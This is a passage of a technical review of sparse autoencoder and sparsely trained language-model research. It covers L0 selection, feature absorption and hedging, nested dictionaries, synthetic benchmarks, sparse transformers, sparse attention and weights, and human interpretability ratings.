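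They also prove a more general result for a simplified TopK autoencoder. If some inputs have more active features than the code allows, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments, because it implies positive mixing between any two features that sometimes occur together. In the experiments, uncorrelated features didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. This is probably because the simplified autoencoder has no offsets. An offset in the reconstruction can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents only need to correct for departures from that average.

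### Why the more accurate dictionary can be the wrong one

A larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned all the features. At an L0 of 18, it mixed some of them but still learned many correctly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and those for common features were affected most.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder from the true features and also limited it to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 new inputs, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder, whose dictionary was wrong.

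This is a serious problem for the accuracy–sparsity curves that researchers use to compare designs. Below the true L0, the trained autoencoders always reconstructed more accurately than the true features did. A training method that found the true features would therefore look worse than existing methods in a comparison at low L0. The curves still measure reconstruction accuracy, but a lower error at the same L0 is evidence of a better dictionary only if L0 is high enough.

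Setting L0 too low also did more lasting damage than setting it too high. When L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 during training, the autoencoder still learned the correct features, but when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents stayed wrong. This fits the earlier evidence that training at a higher L0 can produce better directions.

### Estimating the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require the true features. Their measure is the average similarity between the dictionary's directions:

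c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions move closer together. For example, two latents for perpendicular features have a similarity of 0. If both mix in a third feature, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to it, their similarity to each other rises to 0.09.

In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions. For an autoencoder with only 25 latents, the minimum was near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. A narrow dictionary should therefore have a lower L0 than a wide one.

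They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared c_dec with sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a labelled concept, on more than 100 tasks. In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked near the same L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

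The agreement between two different measures is good evidence that a very low L0 damages the latents, but weaker evidence that 200 is correct. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the c_dec curve is nearly flat over a long stretch above 200, and its lowest point is somewhere in that stretch. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using c_dec alongside other tests to rule out bad values, not to find an exact optimum. c_dec also tracks probing results less well at high L0 and requires training a series of autoencoders. Their method for adjusting L0 automatically during training worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

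The measure also assumes that separate features have nearly perpendicular directions. If related features have similar directions, the dictionary with the lowest c_dec may not be the most faithful one.

A single L0 may not suit every latent. In a BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to mix features less than at an L0 of 200, and others more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why it did better on probing at high L0.

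### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also distort latents when the dictionary has room for every feature. This happens when one feature occurs only together with another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" is never active without a feature for "starts with S". Suppose that the two directions are perpendicular, have length 1 and are each active at a strength of 1. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another keeps the "starts with S" latent but replaces the "short" latent with one that points halfway between the two directions:

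| Word | Code with separate latents | L0 | L1 | Code with a merged latent | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly. The merged latent lowers L0 and L1, so a penalty on either favours it. But the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on "short", and someone who looked only at examples where it fires would have no reason to expect this.

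Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and reproduced it with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered all of them. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, without changing how often feature 1 occurred. The latent for feature 0 no longer fired when feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two latents stayed correct.

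They looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using hundreds of public autoencoders from Google DeepMind, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The task was to identify the first letter of a word, so they knew the right answers but not how the model represents them. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation vector, and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They then measured that latent's precision (the share of its firings that were on words starting with the letter) and recall (the share of words starting with the letter on which it fired).

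No autoencoder matched the probe. Sparser autoencoders tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and denser ones the reverse. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. The best L0 varied between letters, however, and Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results.

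One latent at layer 3, in an autoencoder with an L0 of 59, had an F1 score of 0.81 for words starting with S but did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent had about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the "starts with S" probe but was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent. Removing the probe's direction from the "short" latent first made this effect nearly vanish, so the model was relying on the absorbed "starts with S" direction.

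A case counted as absorption when all the main latents for a letter were inactive, the probe was correct, and one other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption was more common in sparser and wider autoencoders. It also appeared in autoencoders trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with either an L1 penalty or, for Llama, TopK. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. This measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

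Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which several more specific latents replace a general one. For example, one autoencoder had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Sparser autoencoders also split features more often, but a researcher can find the specific latents and combine them. The exceptions that absorption creates are harder to find because they look arbitrary.

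A sparser latent may therefore be easier to describe from the inputs on which it fires, but its failure to fire becomes weaker evidence that the feature is absent. This matters if someone uses the latent to detect deception or bias.

### Feature hedging

An autoencoder with too few latents has a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied it with two perpendicular features and a single latent, which ideally would represent one feature and ignore the other. The latent did so when the features were independent, but it could become a mixture of both when they were correlated.

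Suppose a general feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with a more specific one on 10%, each at a strength of 1. A latent that matches the general feature misses the specific one, so its average squared error is 0.10. Turning its direction about 17 degrees towards the specific feature lowers the average error to 0.07. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore encourages mixing the two features, and a sparsity penalty doesn't counteract this, because the latent fires on the same inputs either way.

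A stronger L1 penalty can prevent a latent from mixing two features if they are positively correlated but also occur separately. A latent that mixes them will sometimes fire on the second feature alone, which adds to L1. In one test, mixing occurred with an L1 weight of 0.001 but not with a weight of 0.1. If the features are negatively correlated, the latent gains a negative component, and a stronger penalty makes no difference. With two latents, the autoencoder learned both correlated features correctly.

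| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Condition | One feature occurs only with another | Features are correlated, and at least one has no latent |
| Effect on the general latent | It fails to fire on some inputs where it should | Its direction contains part of another feature |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

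One test for hedging in language models is to train an autoencoder, add 64 latents, and continue training. If the old latents were hedging, they contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, and their directions should lose those parts. The test measures how far the old directions shift along the new ones, compared with random directions. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the shift was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero with 65,536. Very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders, though much less than a narrow dictionary did.

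In one case they added a single latent, which came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. They expected hedging in pairs like this, where one feature is general and the other specific.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, are an attempt to prevent absorption. They take their name from Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first group to reconstruct the input alone, then a larger group that includes it, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If the groups have sizes m₁ to mₖ, and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main loss is

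L = ‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₘₖ‖²

The first group has room only for general features. If it contains a "starts with S" latent but no latent for "short", its reconstruction would be worse if the "starts with S" latent didn't fire on "short". Training therefore pushes that latent to fire on every word that starts with S.

However, each early group acts as a narrow autoencoder, so it is prone to hedging. In the hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues found that hedging adds some of the specific features to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They gave the early group's loss an adjustable weight and tested it on one general feature with three specific ones. A very large weight led to hedging and a weight of zero led to absorption. At 0.25 the two effects nearly cancelled, and the latents matched the true features almost exactly.

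They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with five nested groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents. Giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one produced better results on sparse probing and two other measures than an ordinary autoencoder or an unweighted Matryoshka autoencoder. A fourth measure improved with higher weights, and they could not explain why. The weighted version reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them, because a single weight can't balance the two effects for every feature.

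### When the correct L0 is not enough

Setting L0 correctly doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder learns the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 true features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input. Their autoencoders had the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20). The features were also independent of one another, which removes the correlations that cause absorption and hedging.

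In one version, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, the rates ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%, because features in language models also seem to vary greatly in frequency.

| Share of true features recovered | TopK | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Equal firing rates | 99.9% | almost none |
| Unequal firing rates | 43% | 7–9% |

With equal rates, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a similarity above 0.8 as a match. The three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal rates, all four explained about 71%. These results support Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim that accurate reconstruction does not imply correct features, but a low L0 is not the cause here.

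Part of the difficulty is probably that so many random directions are crowded into 100 dimensions, where a typical feature has a similarity of about 0.35 to its nearest neighbour. The formula given earlier for random dictionaries suggests that L1 minimisation usually fails here above an L0 of about 14, even when the dictionary is known. TopK could still learn the directions because each one affects many inputs, so errors in individual codes can average out. For a wide dictionary in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the same formula gave a limit of about 330. The failure of the other designs in 100 dimensions may therefore be weak evidence of how they would do in Gemma.

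Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for every input, which leaves training less freedom to find other solutions. They did not test this explanation separately. It is a little surprising, because the true number of active features varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to such variation.

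The results with unequal rates look less bad when features are weighted by how often they occur, because the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common ones. Under the chosen rates, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK therefore missed more than half of the features but probably only a small part of the activity. The missed features would matter far more to someone looking for a rare behaviour than to someone describing typical text.

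### A larger synthetic benchmark

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to make synthetic data more realistic by combining several difficulties in one model. The model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can occur only with its general feature, and features under the same general feature never occur together. Firing rates are very unequal, and there are also weaker correlations between features. The standard autoencoder has only 4,096 latents because they assume that real dictionaries are also too narrow.

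They compared five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs at each. They measured reconstruction and how well each latent's firing matched the presence of its closest true feature.

- Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents, with a peak F1 score of about 0.88, despite relatively poor reconstruction.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally well on most measures.
- Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time by a greedy search, had the best reconstruction but poor latents.
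- Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, as in the first-letter experiments.

The latents did not come close to matching the true features perfectly at any value of L0. Linear probes trained on the same activations reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison favours the probes, since they had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature. Even so, their accuracy shows that the information was present in the activations and easy to read, so overlap between features cannot explain most of the autoencoders' errors.

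The matching pursuit results also qualify the earlier theory, in which a simple encoder seemed to be an obstacle to finding the sparsest code. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more by reducing the number of dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its latents matched the features less well. They conclude that a more powerful encoder can exploit accidental overlaps to reconstruct inputs without learning the features.

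Other researchers have started using the benchmark to test evaluation methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains 35 autoencoders on this data, five designs at seven values of L0 each. It adds three deliberately damaged autoencoders, such as one with its dictionary directions shuffled, and a perfect one made from the first 4,096 true features. A trustworthy evaluation method should rank the perfect one first and the damaged ones last.

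### How far synthetic data resembles a language model

In all these experiments, each feature is a single direction, and an activation vector is a sum of these directions. Some language model features don't fit this description. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues that found concepts arranged in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how many belong to hierarchies, so experimenters have to guess these settings.

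The guesses have some support. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scaled the benchmark's activation vectors to match a layer of Pythia-160M. They estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including the strong latents and weak reconstruction of Matryoshka autoencoders. But researchers already knew of these patterns when they built the benchmark, and a real model could show the same patterns for different reasons.

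Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder that fails under such favourable assumptions is unlikely to succeed on a language model. This argument is persuasive for the five-feature model, which is simpler than any language model in every respect, but less so for the 3,200 features of Korznikov and colleagues, which are probably more crowded than those of a real model. In either case, success on synthetic data proves little, because real activations may contain structure that the synthetic data lacks.

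Absorption and the damage from a very low L0 are the best-supported results, because they also appear in language models. Hedging has some support too, because old latents change when new ones are added to the dictionary. The exact L0 at which a dictionary becomes correct has much less support outside synthetic data.

Like the theorems, these experiments address whether an autoencoder recovers features, but they don't test whether people can understand those features. An intermediate approach is to train a language model to be sparse from the start, so that its own neurons may be simple enough to study directly.

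## Models trained to be sparse

A sparse autoencoder describes an existing network, so if its latents are easy to interpret, it is hard to tell why. A more direct test is to train two networks that differ only in sparsity and compare their neurons. This also avoids reconstruction error, because the neurons studied are the ones the network computes with.

Sparsity limits what a network can learn, so a sparse network might have simpler neurons only because it does less. Researchers therefore usually compare it with an ordinary (dense) network that predicts text equally well.

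### L1 penalties on a network's own neurons

The most obvious way to make neurons sparse is to add their L1 norm to the training loss:

L = cross-entropy + α(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

Here aⱼ is the activity of neuron j. Training can lower this penalty without making the activity sparser, as it can in an autoencoder without fixed direction lengths. It can shrink the weights and offset that feed a ReLU neuron and enlarge the neuron's outgoing weights to match. Ordinary networks have no constraint that prevents this.

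Even a penalty that does make activity sparser can cause polysemantic neurons, as one did in the work by Lecomte and colleagues mentioned earlier.

### SoLU and hidden features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function instead of the loss. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest entries get most of the total. A strong input to one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a weaker pattern spread over several neurons shrinks. This should make the network more likely to give each feature its own neuron.

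SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step, which subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, removed this loss. SoLU models with this step and 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Some of the authors then rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages where it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 rated in each model, which could easily be chance. LayerNorm without SoLU produced about half of the gain in a 16-layer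 model.

LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does, as an example with four neurons shows:

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the spread-out pattern is about a seventh as long as the concentrated one, so a person looking for strong activations would miss it. LayerNorm then makes the two patterns the same length, so later layers can use both.

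Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that SoLU made some features easier to see by hiding others in small activations. They later noted that their rating method was probably a poor guide for such experiments, because a neuron can respond to one concept when it fires strongly and to several when it fires weakly.

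### The Sparse Transformer

A stricter approach is to set the small activations to exactly zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this by placing a TopK step, the same cut-off that TopK autoencoders use, inside every MLP of a small language model:

MLP output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in and V_out are the weights into and out of the neurons. On each token, only the K most active neurons in a layer contribute to the output, so the layer can't pass on information through weak activity in the others.

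Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of the model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each version had five layers and a residual stream of 256 entries. The number of neurons per layer was 256 times a width multiplier M, which ranged from 1 to 64, and K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. All versions used the same random seed and the same data in the same order.

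#### What sparsity costs

A simple formula fits the final losses fairly well, explaining 94% of their variation:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Going from K = 64 to K = 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the MLP about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. Given the uncertainty in the two exponents, that factor could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3. The formula is also not very precise for differences this small. For the main model, with M = 32 and K = 8, it predicts a loss of 1.44, but the actual loss was 1.466, an error more than half as large as the predicted difference between K = 64 and K = 8.

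Korznikov and colleagues conclude that moderate widening can make up for strong sparsity, but the figure of 2.3 comes from comparing two sparse models. The main model, which uses eight neurons per token, had eight times as many neurons as the dense model that matched its loss (M = 4). Choosing the eight most active neurons requires computing the activity of all 8,192 in the layer, so the extra width adds computation. Widening also has limits, since 23% of neurons were dead at M = 64 and K = 8, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

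#### Are the neurons easier to interpret?

To compare the neurons, Korznikov and colleagues used an automated interpretability score, in which a language model describes a neuron and then uses the description to guess where it fires. Guessing at random scores 0.5. They scored 100 random neurons from each of four models:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, M = 1 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
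| Dense, M = 4 (equal loss) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, M = 32 (equal width) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The equal-width comparison is the most informative because the two models have the same data, seed and number of neurons. The sparse model scores 0.37 above chance and the dense model scores 0.17 above. Width may help a little, but it can't explain most of the gap.

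This is good evidence that limiting activity during training made the neurons easier to describe. It doesn't show how the benefit depends on the amount of sparsity, because the only sparse model scored had K = 8. Each model was also trained only once.

Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for every one, such as loud noises, planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story. Weak firings sometimes fit the concept less well. One neuron fired most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". It also fired, at a tenth of its peak, on the first word of "It was foolish to throw the telephone away", which has no obvious connection. TopK keeps only the eight most active neurons, but one of those eight can still fire weakly on something unrelated.

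#### Small circuits

A circuit is a group of components that together produce a particular behaviour. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit of neurons that could preserve this prediction with all other neurons set to zero. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability, and removing only those eleven cut it to a fifth. One of them responded to hunger, and setting it to a strongly negative value made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

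Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer preserved 95% of the probability, with a median of 12 and a range of 3 to 49. But a small circuit is not always the whole explanation. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90% of the original probability, so other neurons could also produce the prediction. The model was at least 80% confident on every prompt. They report no matching circuits for the dense models, so the scores are better evidence than the circuits that sparsity made the difference.

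#### Testing autoencoders against known neurons

The Sparse Transformer is also a middle case between synthetic data and an ordinary language model. Its MLP output is by construction a sum of at most eight known directions, one per active neuron, but the model learned those directions from text rather than being given them by an experimenter.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on the output of the middle layer, giving it the correct number of latents (8,192) and the correct K (8). They also trained a transcoder, which has a similar structure but predicts the MLP's output from its input. For each neuron, they found the latent with the most similar direction and averaged the similarities.

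| | Normalised squared error | Average similarity to the true output direction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

A similarity of 0.465 is an angle of about 62 degrees. The best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24. The autoencoder did better than chance, but its typical latent was still far from the neuron it matched best, even though its reconstructions were accurate. This agrees with the synthetic experiments, in which a low error didn't guarantee the right features either. The average weights all neurons equally, however often they fire, so the match may be better for neurons that fire often.

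The transcoder still outperformed the autoencoder with K set to 4 or 16 and with BatchTopK or Matryoshka training. It has more information because its input includes what determines which neurons fire, whereas the autoencoder receives only their sum.

In a second experiment, a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons was trained to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity mapped mostly onto about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed patterns involving body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. So compressing a sparse layer can produce polysemantic neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. This doesn't show that polysemantic neurons in ordinary models arose the same way, because those models never had a sparse layer to imitate.

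### Sparse attention

Attention moves information between tokens in a language model. Each token receives a weighted average of vectors from other tokens. A softmax usually produces the weights, so none is exactly zero. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, their L1 norm is always 1, and penalizing it has no effect. Making the weights sparse requires replacing the softmax with a different function or penalizing L0.

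One such function is sparsemax, which returns the list of non-negative weights adding up to 1 that is closest to the input scores. For scores of (1, 0.8, 0.1), softmax gives (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) and sparsemax gives (0.6, 0.4, 0). It seems natural to take the zero to mean that the third token didn't matter.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this reading on three text classification tasks, two on sentiment and one on topic. Attention usually acts on internal vectors, and the vector at a given position also contains information from other words, so a weight of zero on that position doesn't mean that the word there had no influence. The researchers used gradients to measure how much each internal vector depended on each input word, and found that this dependence was spread over many words with both softmax and sparsemax.

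They also compared attention weights with the measured importance of each word. On film reviews, the agreement got weaker as attention got sparser. They acknowledge that their measures of importance are not ground truth, but the result does not support the idea that sparse attention identifies the words that mattered. Another result is hard to use because they write that importance became more spread out as attention got sparser, while the negative correlations they report imply the opposite under their own definition of the sparsity setting.

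*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) reports a more favourable result on a task with a known answer, where attention has to pick the relevant patch from several. Sparsemax improved how often attention picked the right patch by more than 10%. Penalties on the entropy of the attention weights also made them sparser, but brought no improvement. Sparsity may therefore help when each position stands for a separate piece of the input, but even then the benefit depends on the method used to produce it.

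More recent work uses sparse attention to simplify circuits. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues added an on–off gate to every connection between two tokens in trained models. They then trained the models further to minimise the expected number of open gates, which is an L0 penalty, while holding the loss near a target.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
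|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Final losses were within 0.01 of the targets. Explaining 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on a task required up to four times fewer attention heads (the separate units that do the averaging) and up to 100 times fewer connections between components in the sparse models. This is consistent with the 2021 result, because Draye and colleagues measured how many parts a circuit has, while Meister and colleagues tested whether attention weights show which words matter.

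### Sparse weights

All the methods so far limit activity, which changes with every token, but a network can also be trained so that most of its fixed weights are zero. A neuron in the Sparse Transformer rarely fires, but when it does, it can read from and write to all 256 entries of the residual stream. In a weight-sparse network, a neuron has only a few connections, however often it fires. This makes it easier to trace what each neuron does, while sparse activity leaves fewer neurons to examine for a given token.

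In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many neurons and channels (single entries of the model's internal vectors) as they could while the model still solved the task, fixing the removed parts at their average activity. The circuits that remained in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar loss.

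The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Researchers can use this kind of understanding to predict mistakes, as a second circuit shows. To tell whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average. The full model did start closing nested lists wrongly as they got longer, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

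These are the clearest explanations in this area, but Gao and colleagues studied three circuits that they chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. Circuits for harder tasks still contained polysemantic nodes. The number of connections is also only an indirect measure of how well a person can understand a circuit.

More sparsity improved some measures and worsened others. With the total number of weights fixed, keeping fewer of them non-zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Each node's activity also tended to be harder to replace with a simple on-off value, though that result was noisy. Making activations sparser improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size up to a point, then worsened it.

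A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models, including Pythia-70M.

### How far this has scaled

| Design | Largest model | Cost | Evidence of interpretability |
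|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | 50 billion parameters | Almost none | Quick ratings by people, with little or no gain at the largest size |
| Sparse Transformer | 5 layers, 8,192 neurons each | 8 times the width of a dense model with equal loss | Automated scores and small circuits |
| Sparse attention added after training | 7 billion parameters | Loss up by about 0.04 | Smaller circuits |
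| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100–1,000 times the computation of an equally able dense model | Smaller circuits, three of them explained by hand |

The Sparse Transformer gives the strongest causal evidence that sparse activity makes neurons easier to describe, but only in a tiny model trained on children's stories. Its neurons respond to concrete things like loud noises, and nobody knows whether abstract knowledge or reasoning would separate into neurons that are as easy to describe. SoLU's benefit shrank in the largest model, which is a reason for caution. Sparse attention has been used in models large enough to be useful, but it leaves the MLP neurons as dense as before.

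The main obstacle to using sparse weights is the amount of compute they require. Barez and colleagues also list unstable training as a limitation, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse-weight models ever to match dense ones in efficiency. Current hardware is built to multiply full blocks of numbers, and even a chip designed for sparse weights would need extra space for wiring to route each weight individually. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to transfer the change to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense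 model with only four layers.

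## How well people and language models can describe sparser features

The automated score that favoured the Sparse Transformer measures how well a language model can describe a neuron. Most claims about the interpretability of sparse autoencoders are based on similar scores, because human judgement is slow. At two minutes per latent, one person would need over a year of full-time work to rate a dictionary of 65,536 latents. Studies of people are therefore small, but they test understanding more directly.

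### What people can recognise

In a word-intrusion test, people see five words in random order and try to pick the one that doesn't belong. Four are the words that most activate one unit, and the fifth barely activates it. If the four share a meaning, the fifth should be easy to spot, whereas random guessing would find it 20% of the time.

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, used this test on word vectors, years before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. They trained an autoencoder with 1,000 latents on two widely used sets of vectors, GloVe and word2vec. Its loss held the average activity of each latent to about 15% and pushed individual values towards 0 or 1. For comparison, they tested the original vectors and an earlier sparse method that uses an L1 penalty. Three paid workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. These are the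 shares of 300 questions that they got right:

| | Original vectors | Earlier sparse method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The workers did barely better than chance on the original GloVe vectors and much better on SPINE's. The earlier method also produced sparse vectors but helped much less, so sparsity alone doesn't explain SPINE's gain. Part of the gap between the two methods may come from tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings with an automatic measure of whether a unit's top words belong together, while they ran the earlier method with its authors' recommended settings.

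Agreement between the workers is weaker evidence than accuracy, because people can agree on a pattern unrelated to the unit. All three workers chose the same word on 22% of the questions about original GloVe vectors, compared with the 4% expected from independent guessing, but their answers were still mostly wrong.

In a later study, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues asked people to rate latents from Gated and standard sparse autoencoders. The Gated design described earlier often needs half as many active latents for the same accuracy, but this doesn't show that its latents are easier to understand. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which design each came from. For each latent, they looked mainly at the passages where it fired most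 strongly, wrote an explanation if they could, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable.

With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than standard latents from the same layer and the same rater. That is roughly equivalent to one latent in eight moving up one step. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.26, though the paper labels it 90% in one place and 95% in another. A test of whether Gated latents are more interpretable gave p = 0.06, so the study doesn't settle whether they have a small advantage or none. The raters were the paper's authors and their colleagues, who all had experience interpreting latents, so the results may not apply to newcomers.

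Neither study varied L0 while keeping everything else the same. Karvonen and colleagues write that earlier work, including a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, found the most interpretable latents at L0 values between 20 and 200. Their own benchmark covers a wider range of L0 values but uses a language model instead of a human rater.

### How a language model scores a description

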